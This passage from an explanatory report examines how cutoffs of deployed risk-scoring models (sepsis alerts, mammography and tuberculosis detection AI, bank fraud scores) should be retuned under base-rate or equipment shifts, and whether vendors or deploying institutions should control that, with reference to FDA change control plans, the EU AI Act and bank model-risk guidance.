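| 0.5% | Top 6.5% | 1.545 | 1.1% | 6,500 | 87 | 6% |
| 0.5% | Corrected scores | 2.208 | 5.2% | about 1,660 | about 195 | 18% |

Holding the flag rate constant and correcting for cost move the cutoff in opposite directions. In the surge, the percentile rule raises the cutoff because there are more high scores and only 6,500 places, while the correction lowers it because a middling score now carries more risk. In the lull, the percentile rule lowers the cutoff to fill its places, and the correction raises it. An institution that says "We adjust our cutoff when conditions change" could be following either policy, so its statement gives little indication of whether it catches more or fewer cases in an epidemic.

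If one missed case counts as 18 false alarms, the fixed cutoff's errors over the month in the surge are equivalent to about 26,300 false alarms, compared with about 34,900 for the percentile rule and 21,500 for corrected scores. In the lull, the totals are about 6,800, 7,700 and 4,900 respectively. Corrected scores therefore give a total 18% lower than the fixed cutoff's in the surge and 28% lower in the lull, provided the estimated base rate is right.

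The correction would look good on few of the usual performance measures. In the surge, its PPV is the lowest of the three. In the lull, it misses almost twice as many cases as the fixed cutoff, and sensitivity drops from 80% to 61%. It avoids about 38 false alarms for each of the 95 extra missed cases, which is a good exchange if one missed case counts as much as 18 false alarms, but a manager would have to explain this to people who see only the increase in missed cases. Most dashboards don't show the one quantity that stays constant, which is the risk of a case at the cutoff.

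Staff also have to answer 16,500 flags in the surge, about two and a half times the usual 6,500. If overwork makes each false alarm more harmful, the cost formula raises the cutoff again. But even if the harm doubled, there would still be about 11,800 flags, more than the fixed cutoff produces. The fixed cutoff would be right only if a false alarm had become about three times as harmful as before, and the percentile rule only if it had become about seven times as harmful. That could happen on a ward with no nurses to spare, but it would be harder to argue for a bank that can hire more investigators.

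If the institution knows only that the base rate is between 0.5% and 6%, a true risk of 5.2% could correspond to any printed score from 1.7% to 18%. Flores and colleagues point out that the model then has to be calibrated across the whole range of cutoffs it might need, rather than only at a single one.

### When the cases themselves look different

The method depends on new true cases resembling earlier true cases, and new non-cases resembling earlier non-cases. If they don't, correcting the scores can be worse than leaving them alone.

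Suppose the base rate in the running example stays at 2%, but a new scanner raises every score by about 0.24. The system now flags 9,500 cases, as it would if the base rate had risen to 6%. The confusion-matrix formula therefore estimates the base rate at 6%, and the institution lowers its cutoff to 1.186. This increases the number of flags to about 18,600, only one in ten of which is a true case. The institution should have raised the cutoff by 0.24, which would have restored the original 6,500 flags. The percentile rule would have done that automatically, although it was the worst of the three policies in the real surge.

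The method that Roschewitz and colleagues developed for new mammography scanners assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same and adjusts the new scanner's scores until their distribution matches the old scanner's. On one unseen scanner this reduced the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, and as few as 250 unlabelled cases were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. When scores rise overall, this method lowers them while prior correction raises them further, so the right choice depends on which method's assumption holds. The researchers warn against using their method for automatic recalibration when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest that a delay of a few days would let a person investigate.

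In a later study, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to tell the two causes apart. They compare new images with a reference set, using both the model's outputs and general features of the images. When they find a difference, they estimate the new prevalence and resample the reference set to match it. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence. If it remains, they conclude that the images themselves have changed. In simulations with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts from 1,000 images, 89% of scanner and site changes from about 500, and 85% of cases where both had changed from 1,000.

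That is accurate enough to be useful, though the tasks were relatively easy for this purpose. The mammography task was to grade breast density, which every image shows. In the Swiss screening programme described earlier, 1,000 mammograms would include about six with cancer, and a doubling of that number would be hard to see in the scores.

Sometimes the estimated base rate is impossible, which is a clear warning. The earlier figures for Epic's sepsis model imply a sensitivity of 33% and a false positive rate of about 17%, with alerts on 18% of hospital stays. If that last share had merely doubled, the confusion-matrix formula would have put the prevalence of sepsis at about 119%. A hospital that had tried prior correction in April 2020 might have learned from this that its patients no longer resembled the old ones, but not where to put the cutoff. Lipton and colleagues describe a subtler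 check. If only the base rate has changed, the old data, reweighted to the estimated class frequencies, should resemble the new data.

The assumption suits some kinds of prediction better than others. Flores and colleagues defend it for diagnosis, where the patient's existing disease causes the findings the model uses. They say different methods are needed when the inputs help cause the outcome, as in predicting how long a patient will survive. The Veterans Health Administration's risk score, which predicts deaths and hospital stays over the next 90 days, looks closer to the second kind. If patients' risk factors change and the model already takes them into account, its predictions adjust automatically, and prior correction would count the same change twice.

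The three-group clinic from the opening section shows the size of the error. When sicker patients arrived, every individual risk estimate stayed correct, and the expected number of ill patients rose from 27 to 77 in every 1,000. Someone who noticed the higher base rate and applied the correction would raise the 1% risks to about 3%, the 10% risks to 25% and the 50% risks to 75%. The corrected scores would predict 146 ill patients, nearly twice the real number, even though the base rate used was right.

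*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes an assumption that is easier to satisfy. It lets the base rate change differently across values of a chosen feature, such as age, and requires only that the remaining inputs keep the same distribution within each class at a given value of that feature. This would suit an epidemic that mainly affects older people. The correction then uses a separate base rate for each age group, each estimated from fewer cases.

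If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, unlabelled scores may not show it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they can meet a precision target, using a benchmark of requests to a virtual assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75%. Correcting for the exact new base rate restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the outcomes was harder to correct. When it affected 5% of cases, recalibrating with fresh labels brought precision back to 91% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. When it affected 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

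## The case for control by the vendor

Correcting a model's scores requires knowing what base rate they reflect and being able to tell a real rise in cases from a new scanner that reads high. Many hospitals and banks lack this knowledge. The vendor built the model and may supply it to hundreds of sites, so it is often in the best position to find out. This is the main reason to let the vendor monitor the system and decide when to retune it, while hospitals and banks report problems instead of fixing them locally.

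### What data from many sites can show

Suppose a hospital confirms 50 cases of sepsis a month, and its system has a sensitivity of 80%. In most months, the measured sensitivity would vary by chance between about 69% and 91%, so the hospital could easily overlook a fall to 75%. A vendor with outcomes from 100 such hospitals would have 5,000 cases a month and could measure sensitivity to within about one percentage point. It would notice the fall in the first month, provided sensitivity fell at most of the sites.

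Comparing sites also helps to find the cause. If alerts rise at every hospital soon after its first COVID-19 patient, as they broadly did in the 24-hospital study, a faulty laboratory feed at one hospital can't explain the rise. An increase only at hospitals that have installed a particular scanner suggests that the scanner is the cause. The Swiss mammography study had only 35 cancers imaged on Philips machines, and a vendor with customers in several countries could collect far more.

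The vendor also knows things about the model that a hospital cannot learn from its own data, such as how the developers sampled the training cases and what has changed between versions. If a hospital chose a cutoff of 6 for one version, a score of 6 may represent a different risk after an update.

### One tested product or hundreds of local ones

If 300 hospitals each set their own cutoff, the vendor's validation study may not describe the errors at any of them. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 confirmed true cases. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to check the records of about 12,000 randomly chosen patients to find them, and few hospitals would probably try. Checking all 300 hospitals this way would take about 3.7 million records.

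This argument is much stronger for refitted models than for cutoffs. A validation study that keeps the raw scores can report the sensitivity and false positive rate at every possible cutoff, so one study could cover all 300 settings if the hospitals had similar patients and equipment. A hospital that refits the model's weights creates a new model that the vendor's study doesn't cover.

Makers of medical devices must also run a quality system, a set of procedures for testing, approving and documenting changes to their products. A hospital that only uses a device doesn't have to run one.

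Product liability is another reason for the vendor to keep control. Under the traditional American rule, a seller is strictly liable for a defective product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. A local alteration can therefore give the vendor a defence and leave an injured patient to work out whose setting caused the error. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer.

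It seems fair that whoever is liable for the errors should also control the threshold that produces them. That could be the vendor, but a hospital could in principle accept both the liability and the control.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that puts the vendor in charge of changes to medical AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new marketing submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without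 a new submission.

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Both versions recommend a plan with three parts.

The first part is the description of modifications. In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, each with the performance it should achieve. The manufacturer says whether software will make a change automatically or a person will review and install it. FDA suggests limiting how far automatic changes can go. The manufacturer also says whether a change will be global (the same on every device) or local (different between hospitals or patients). For a local change, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions would justify it.

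The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change:

1. **Data management:** how it will collect new cases, establish their true status and keep test cases separate from training cases.
2. **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger the work. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data, an observed drift or a date on the calendar.
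3. **Performance evaluation:** what tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks set in advance. The manufacturer compares it with both the original device and the latest version.
4. **Update procedures:** how it will install the change, tell users about it and monitor the results.

If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the device as it was.

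The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change separately, then covers how the changes interact and their combined effect. A series of individually harmless adjustments could still make the device worse.

FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes, but it poses many of the details as questions. It asks how the manufacturer will notice worse performance in particular patient groups, and whether it will have criteria for rolling back an update. It also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to monitor real-world performance beyond the general requirements "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" A vendor could therefore propose a plan with little monitoring or no rollback, though FDA could refuse to authorise it.

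If the plan specified a change and the manufacturer followed the protocol in making it, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead without a new submission. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new submission. So will most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

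The FDA applies the second condition strictly. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to depart from the protocol's reference standard, the method for deciding what is true of each case. The change then needs a new submission. A sepsis vendor might have had the same problem in April 2020. If its protocol didn't specify whether severe COVID-19 counted as sepsis, the vendor would have had to revise the reference standard before testing a new version.

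### Whether a plan can cover a new cutoff

FDA's example closest to a sepsis alert is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. FDA's hypothetical plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

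In the first scenario, the retrained model passes both tests. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and installs the new version without a new submission. In the second, retraining doesn't reduce false alarms, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability would require a new submission, because the plan included no methods for testing such predictions.

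Neither scenario involves moving a cutoff, and FDA's list of suitable changes doesn't mention cutoffs. But FDA says the list is not comprehensive, and it includes changes to quantitative measures of performance, which would naturally include sensitivity and the false positive rate. FDA's questions for manufacturers also allow for cutoff changes. FDA asks whether each planned change requires retraining, which implies that some don't. Moving a cutoff trades sensitivity against specificity, and FDA asks how the manufacturer will make sure that a gain in one such measure does not cause too large a loss in another.

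So a plan can probably cover a new cutoff if it specifies the change and FDA accepts the tests. The intensive-care plan in the example does not cover one, because it describes only retraining. A manufacturer that changed the cutoff without retraining would be making a change outside its plan, even if the result passed both tests.

A higher cutoff might well pass the plan's tests. In the running example, where sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, raising the cutoff until sensitivity falls to 77% reduces the false positive rate to about 4%. That removes about a fifth of the false alarms, though the model is no better at telling true cases from non-cases. If the plan allowed sensitivity to fall by five points, the new cutoff would pass, given enough test cases. But the manufacturer could not keep raising the cutoff every year, because the allowed fall is measured from the original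 device.

The same two tests would reject the base-rate corrections from the previous section. When the base rate rises to 6%, the corrected cutoff raises sensitivity to 90% but also raises the false positive rate to 12%, so it fails the false positive test. When the base rate falls to 0.5%, sensitivity drops to 61%, far outside any reasonable margin. Yet both corrections reduced the total cost of errors. A vendor that wants to retune for base-rate changes would need a plan with a different criterion for passing, such as the total cost of errors or the true risk of patients at the cutoff.

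FDA may be open to this. In its ventilator example, a manufacturer that follows its protocol can retrain the model for particular sites, and the new labelling explains how the model "accounts for local experience and prevalence". Because the example covers retraining a model rather than changing its cutoff, it supports a plan for cutoffs only indirectly. Such a plan might let the vendor move the raw cutoff in the running example between 1.2 and 2.2 when checks show that a hospital's base rate has changed. The vendor would test each new setting on recent local cases and restore the old one if missed cases exceeded a limit.

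### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates many of the same decisions, but gives explicit duties to the deploying institution (the "deployer") as well as the vendor (the "provider"). Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and the systems that public agencies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Credit scoring systems also count as high-risk, but the Act explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's payment-fraud model probably falls outside these requirements.

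| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Monitors the system by following the provider's instructions |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Informs the provider immediately, then the authorities |
| Signs of danger to health, safety or rights | Investigates and corrects the problem | Informs the provider and the authorities, and suspends use |
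| Substantial modification | Must have the system assessed again | Takes on the provider's duties if it makes one |

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The EU's exception resembles the American plan, but it is part of the general assessment and has no separate authorisation procedure.

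Under the Act's definition, whether a new cutoff counts as a substantial modification depends largely on the provider's original documents. If they give a hospital a range of cutoffs to choose from, a choice within that range is a planned change. If they specify a single cutoff and the hospital moves it far enough to invalidate the stated accuracy, the hospital may have made a substantial modification. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer that makes such a modification takes on provider-level obligations. This gives hospitals a strong incentive to leave the cutoff to the vendor, even when it is plainly wrong for local patients.

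Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules on listed high-risk uses, such as benefits decisions, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The first, on providers' quality management systems, appeared only in October 2026.

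Some medical vendors may be an exception, and may already have to monitor their products two years before most of the other high-risk rules apply to them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the provider's monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI covered by one group of product-safety laws. In the original Act, that group included medical devices.

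### Retuning for an average that fits nobody

A vendor that looks only at pooled results may choose a cutoff that suits the average site but harms some of the others. Suppose it supplies two hospitals, each handling 100,000 cases a month, one with a base rate of 0.5% and the other with 6%. The original cutoff suited a base rate of 2%. The vendor now picks the best single cutoff for the two combined, again counting one missed case as 18 false alarms. The table gives the monthly total of errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

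| Policy | Hospital at 0.5% | Hospital at 6% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original cutoff | 6,800 | 26,300 | 33,100 |
| Best single cutoff for both | 8,700 | 23,100 | 31,800 |
| Best cutoff for each | 4,900 | 21,500 | 26,400 |

The vendor can truthfully report that retuning reduced the total by 4%, but the hospital with few cases is 29% worse off than if the vendor had done nothing. Equipment can cause the same problem, as researchers in Aberdeen found when a mammography tool's preset cutoff flagged far too many women.

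Vendor control doesn't require a single cutoff, since both the American plan and the Act's rule on planned changes allow local settings. A vendor could test one procedure for choosing cutoffs and use it everywhere, so that each hospital could have its own cutoff without becoming one of hundreds of untested products. This is probably the best version of vendor control, but it requires reliable information from every site, which the vendor may not have.

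The vendor's software produces the scores, but the outcomes are in the hospital's charts, the bank's records of disputed payments or the agency's case files. Measuring sensitivity also requires finding true cases that the system never flagged. The EU's Act requires providers to collect performance data but says only that deployers "may" supply it. A vendor could rely on a few partner hospitals, but these would probably be large ones with research staff. Smaller hospitals did not always follow the same pattern in the 24-hospital study.

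A vendor may also prefer not to find drift. A fall in sensitivity costs money to fix, and reporting it gives customers a reason to complain or leave. The American system does little to counter this. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a presentation for manufacturers, describes the plans as optional. FDA also does not consider it a deviation if a vendor has a plan but leaves it unused. A plan makes it easier for a vendor to retune but does not require it to.

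Pooled data makes this conflict of interest harder to police, because only the vendor can see all the sites. A contract could require the vendor to give each customer its own error rates alongside the average, and to let an outside auditor check the calculations. Deploying institutions also have conflicts of interest, as U.S. Bank showed when it stopped testing below its alert thresholds.

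## The case for control by the deploying institution

A hospital knows how many nurses are on shift and which scanners it recently replaced, even if the vendor knows the model better. Its staff are also the first to see the effects of a bad cutoff. In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed that sepsis alerts had become unmanageable, and the hospital's own committee paused them.

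The staff who answer the alarms and must face the patients they missed also have a good claim to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra true case detected.

### A breast-screening tool in Aberdeen

A vendor's cutoff can be far from what a site needs. Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial cancer-detection tool on the mammograms of 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. The tool scores each woman from 0 to 1, and the vendor's preset cutoff was about 0.11. The vendor had tested the tool on several makes of mammography machine, but not on the model Aberdeen used, only on an older one from the same manufacturer.

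At the preset cutoff, the tool would have called back 26,671 of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had called back 2,774, or 5.0%. The vendor then calculated new cutoffs from local data, including 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the researchers tested the new cutoffs on 45,444 women whose results had not been used to calculate them.

| Who decides | Women called back | Cancers flagged, of 303 | PPV |
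|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, vendor's cutoff | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) | 1.4% |
| Tool, local cutoffs | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) | 10.7% |

The local cutoffs missed 21 more cancers than the vendor's did. They also avoided about 16,000 other callbacks, roughly 760 for each extra cancer missed, and nearly all of those callbacks were unnecessary. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a callback involves, how many appointments the clinic has, and whether a human reader would catch the 21 cancers anyway. The screening service is much better placed than the vendor to answer those questions.

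The service's human readers had already found all 303 cancers, so the table can't show whether the tool would find cancers they miss. Another 138 women in the test group developed cancer between screening rounds, after the service had cleared them. At the local cutoffs, the tool flagged 47 of these women, whereas flagging 13% of women at random would have included about 18. Still, the tool's 13.0% flag rate is well above the UK's acceptable callback rate of under 9%, and the researchers concluded that the tool would work best alongside human readers, as the vendor recommends.

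Aberdeen needed more than one local cutoff. The vendor first set a cutoff of 0.29 for all five machines, but on four of them the share of women called back jumped partway through the study, from 8–13% a month to 24–39%. The date of the jump differed from machine to machine. Using information stored with each image, the researchers found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade to the mammography machines' software. The AI tool had not changed, and the first human reader's performance held steady. The vendor eventually set cutoffs of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for those taken after it.

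A clinic knows when its imaging machines will be upgraded, but the AI vendor may not, since another company makes the machines. That is a reason to let the clinic suspend the AI tool until someone has rechecked the cutoff. But knowing the date helps only if someone expects the upgrade to affect the tool, and staff who can easily read the new images have no reason to suspect that the software can't.

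An institution can also control a cutoff without calculating it. In Aberdeen the vendor calculated every cutoff using data that the screening service supplied, and university data scientists tested the results on outcomes that the vendor could not see. A hospital with a similar arrangement could keep the final decision without employing anyone who can build a model.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

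Epic lets hospitals tune the second version of its sepsis model to their own past patients. All four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* had done this before switching the model on. Even so, the cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 among the four systems.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cutoff for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
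|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Epic had imposed a cutoff of 35 everywhere, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A cutoff of 14 everywhere would have given the other three institutions more false alarms than they needed to reach 60%. That may also not be the right target for all four. To reach it, Michigan has to accept a false positive rate about four times MetroHealth's, and its staff might reasonably choose to catch fewer cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

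A change in prevalence alone can't explain that gap. The researchers suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital, and that complex patients are harder to assess.

Some of the variation comes from how each hospital works. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. No cutoff could have caught these cases in time. Faster laboratory work might help with some of them, and only the hospital can arrange that.

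Research on the model's first version found similar differences. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with multiple conditions, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Changing the cutoff can't fix a model that ranks patients' risk poorly, so a hospital with many such patients may be right to leave the alerts off.

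Findings like these support a proposal called recurring local validation, based on the idea that a good result at one group of hospitals can't establish that a model will work at another, or that it will still work next year. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, reports growing calls to test each model at each clinical site before use and to keep checking it for as long as it is used there. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can count as "fully validated", because patients and medical practice keep changing.

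Repeated checks become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. The four-system study counted patients as septic only if, among other signs, clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. Alerts can prompt those orders, which could turn some false alarms into recorded cases and make the model look more accurate than it is. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because all four systems had previously used alerts from the old version.

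### How tuberculosis programmes choose a cutoff

The World Health Organization (WHO) has endorsed local cutoffs for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In 2021 it conditionally recommended, on low-certainty evidence, that such software could replace human readers for people aged 15 and over. Its expert group had seen the same product, at the same cutoff, perform very differently across settings. WHO therefore called it "essential" to calibrate the cutoff for each setting and population. (Calibration here means choosing a cutoff, not correcting predicted probabilities.) Neither this guideline nor a 2025 WHO policy statement sets a universal cutoff, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*.

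WHO's toolkit for national programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains why settings differ. Typically fewer than 5% of people in community screening have tuberculosis, compared with 10–20% of those who come to a clinic with symptoms. Clinic patients also tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Tuberculosis is harder to see on the X-rays of people with HIV, and smoking can change the texture of the lung. A programme that moved its software from a clinic to a mobile van could not rely on a base-rate correction, because the true cases would be rarer and would also look different.

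The toolkit's most thorough method is simple but laborious. The programme X-rays a sample of the people it intends to screen and tests every participant's sputum for tuberculosis, whatever their score. For each possible cutoff, it can then work out how many people with tuberculosis it would miss and how many laboratory tests it would have to pay for.

The choice of threshold can make a large difference. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened in Uganda. The manufacturer's recommended cutoff of 0.5 flagged 5% of them and caught an estimated 79% of tuberculosis cases. A cutoff of 0.1 flagged 17% and caught an estimated 90%. The team lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 in two steps over five months, partly to use spare laboratory capacity for research. A programme with fewer tests available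 might sensibly have stayed at 0.5.

The team did not test people who scored below 0.1, and calculated both sensitivities by assuming that one in 1,000 of them would have tested positive. If the true figure was three in 1,000, which is the estimated national prevalence, the lower cutoff caught only 75% of cases and the manufacturer's caught 66%.

WHO describes the cutoff as user-defined, but users may be unable to change it themselves. Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for tuberculosis programmes, tells them to contact the manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can change the setting in the software. A programme with full authority over its cutoff may therefore still have to wait for the manufacturer to change it.

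Software updates are another reason to recheck the cutoff. Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary results for two versions of one product at a cutoff of 50 out of 100. Version 6 caught 97% of cases and saved 30% of laboratory tests, whereas version 7 caught 90% and saved 52%. Version 7 was the better product overall, but a programme that needed 97% sensitivity would have had to change its cutoff when it updated. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, consider it essential to track versions and recheck performance after any substantive update.

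### What US regulators ask of banks

American medical regulation mostly leaves changes to the vendor, which can make changes approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Bank regulators instead put the responsibility on the institution that uses the model.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on the risks of banks' models since 2011, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but applies the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own. Sound practice is for the bank to validate the vendor's model, or hire someone to do so, and then keep comparing its outputs with what happens.

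If a model no longer performs as expected, the agencies suggest that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, or applying an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. For example, if thieves have just begun to exploit one kind of payment, the bank might add ten points to the fraud score of every payment of that kind. More of those payments would then cross the cutoff, and the bank would not have to wait for the vendor to retrain the model.

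The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most conventional machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it may not cover a rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount.

The guidance is also not binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who found that a bank had never checked its vendor's cutoff therefore could not criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. TD Bank could still have been punished for its neglected monitoring, which ended in a guilty plea.

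Early retuning therefore depends heavily on the bank's own incentives. The bank often loses money when card fraud gets through, so it has good reason to watch for missed cases. It has less reason to watch for false alarms, which mostly inconvenience customers, or for money laundering, where the suspicious accounts may be profitable. The position may change, since *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

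### Too few cases and too little expertise

Tuberculosis programmes, like single hospitals, often have too few true cases to check a cutoff. WHO calculates that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 cases, which means testing 6,900 people if 2% have the disease and 27,600 if 0.5% do. It warns that the cost may be prohibitive where prevalence is below about 1%. A cheaper design uses 138 known cases and 138 known non-cases from existing records, but people already attending a clinic may differ considerably from those a mobile van will screen.

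Aberdeen's screening service found 450 cancers in three years. At that rate, it would need about 11 months after an equipment upgrade to collect 138 cancers, by which time the machines might be due for another upgrade. But it could restore the old callback rate much sooner, because that requires no confirmed cancers and the jump in callbacks was clear from a month's data, even when a machine had screened only a few hundred women. The service would need confirmed cancers only to check whether sensitivity had fallen.

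The vendor's advantage in data was also limited. The Aberdeen data included so few cancers from upgraded machines that the vendor needed 35 more from the screening service before it could set a stable cutoff.

Lack of skill may be harder to overcome. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* found that tuberculosis programmes without clear guidance chose their cutoffs in ways that were "diverse and unstructured". Stop TB Partnership's module describes several methods, some requiring substantial statistical skill. In the least demanding, called "set and forget", the programme takes a cutoff from the vendor, published research or its own past experience and keeps it for the whole project. This works only if the software performs as it did where the cutoff came from. The module describes that as unlikely but presents the method as an acceptable compromise when resources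 are short.

Another method in the module is to adjust the cutoff whenever results look bad, for example when too few laboratory tests come back positive or the software misses many cases. This is risky when a programme tests only the people above its cutoff. Its staff see every negative result but hardly any of the missed cases, so they will have many more occasions to raise the cutoff than to lower it.

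The Aberdeen researchers doubt that many screening centres could adjust their own cutoffs successfully. They suggest a national framework, with representative national datasets, to help set them. Stop TB Partnership describes a more modest form of help. Programmes that buy one product through a particular procurement scheme receive a calibration study from the manufacturer, which uses at most 200 local X-rays, half of them from people with tuberculosis. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% could be off by about six percentage points either way, which is reasonable for a starting point. But the manufacturer offers the study only once, so it won't help when the population changes.

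### The same score in two places

If every site sets its own cutoff, two patients with the same score may receive different care because they live in different towns. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what the score means. In Aberdeen, images from upgraded machines scored higher for reasons unrelated to cancer. With a single cutoff during the upgrades, a woman scanned on an upgraded machine would have been about three times as likely to be called back as a woman scanned on a machine not yet upgraded. Separate cutoffs treated the women more equally.

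The Ugandan study found that the same score also corresponded to different risks for different groups within one programme. Men aged 15 to 39 had a 2% chance of testing positive at a score of 0.47, whereas women aged 40 and over reached that risk only at 0.89. Setting cutoffs by age and sex raised estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% with no loss of specificity. The gain is small, and a woman of 50 refused a test at a score of 0.8 might ask why a man of 30 was given one at 0.5.

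The objection is stronger when a score means the same risk at both sites and only their budgets or their managers' preferences differ. A national body could limit the effect of such differences by setting a common target and letting each site find the cutoff that meets it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, WHO advises each programme to set a sensitivity target that suits its circumstances and then calibrate locally, and a country could choose one target for all its programmes.

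A shared sensitivity target does not guarantee that patients with the same risk are treated alike. Each of the four Epic cutoffs catches 60% of the sepsis cases at its site. If the locally tuned scores are accurate probabilities, a patient with a 20% risk would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Oregon, Atlanta or Cleveland. A common risk cutoff would remove that difference, but the four health systems would then catch different shares of their septic patients.

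## Whether a change in errors can be seen in time

A vendor or hospital can't sensibly retune a cutoff until someone notices that the errors have changed. Every rule for setting the cutoff depends on this, because even a fixed cutoff needs review once the scores stop matching the risks.

### Four signals

An institution can watch the number of flags, the inputs, the scores or the confirmed outcomes.

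| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Same day | A surge at a fixed cutoff | Most falls in the base rate, and whether the flags are right |
| Inputs | Same day | New equipment, broken data feeds, a different mix of patients | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Scores | Same day | Input changes that affect the model's output | A change in what the same score means |
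| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years later | The errors themselves | Recent errors, and errors in cases nobody checked |

Counting flags is easy, but the count is a weak guide to changes in errors. In the running example, flags fell by only a sixth when the base rate dropped from 2% to 0.5%, and under a percentile rule the share of flagged cases stays constant even when the errors change. A surge in flags is easier to see, but the rise in Epic's alerts in spring 2020 didn't show whether the alerts were right.

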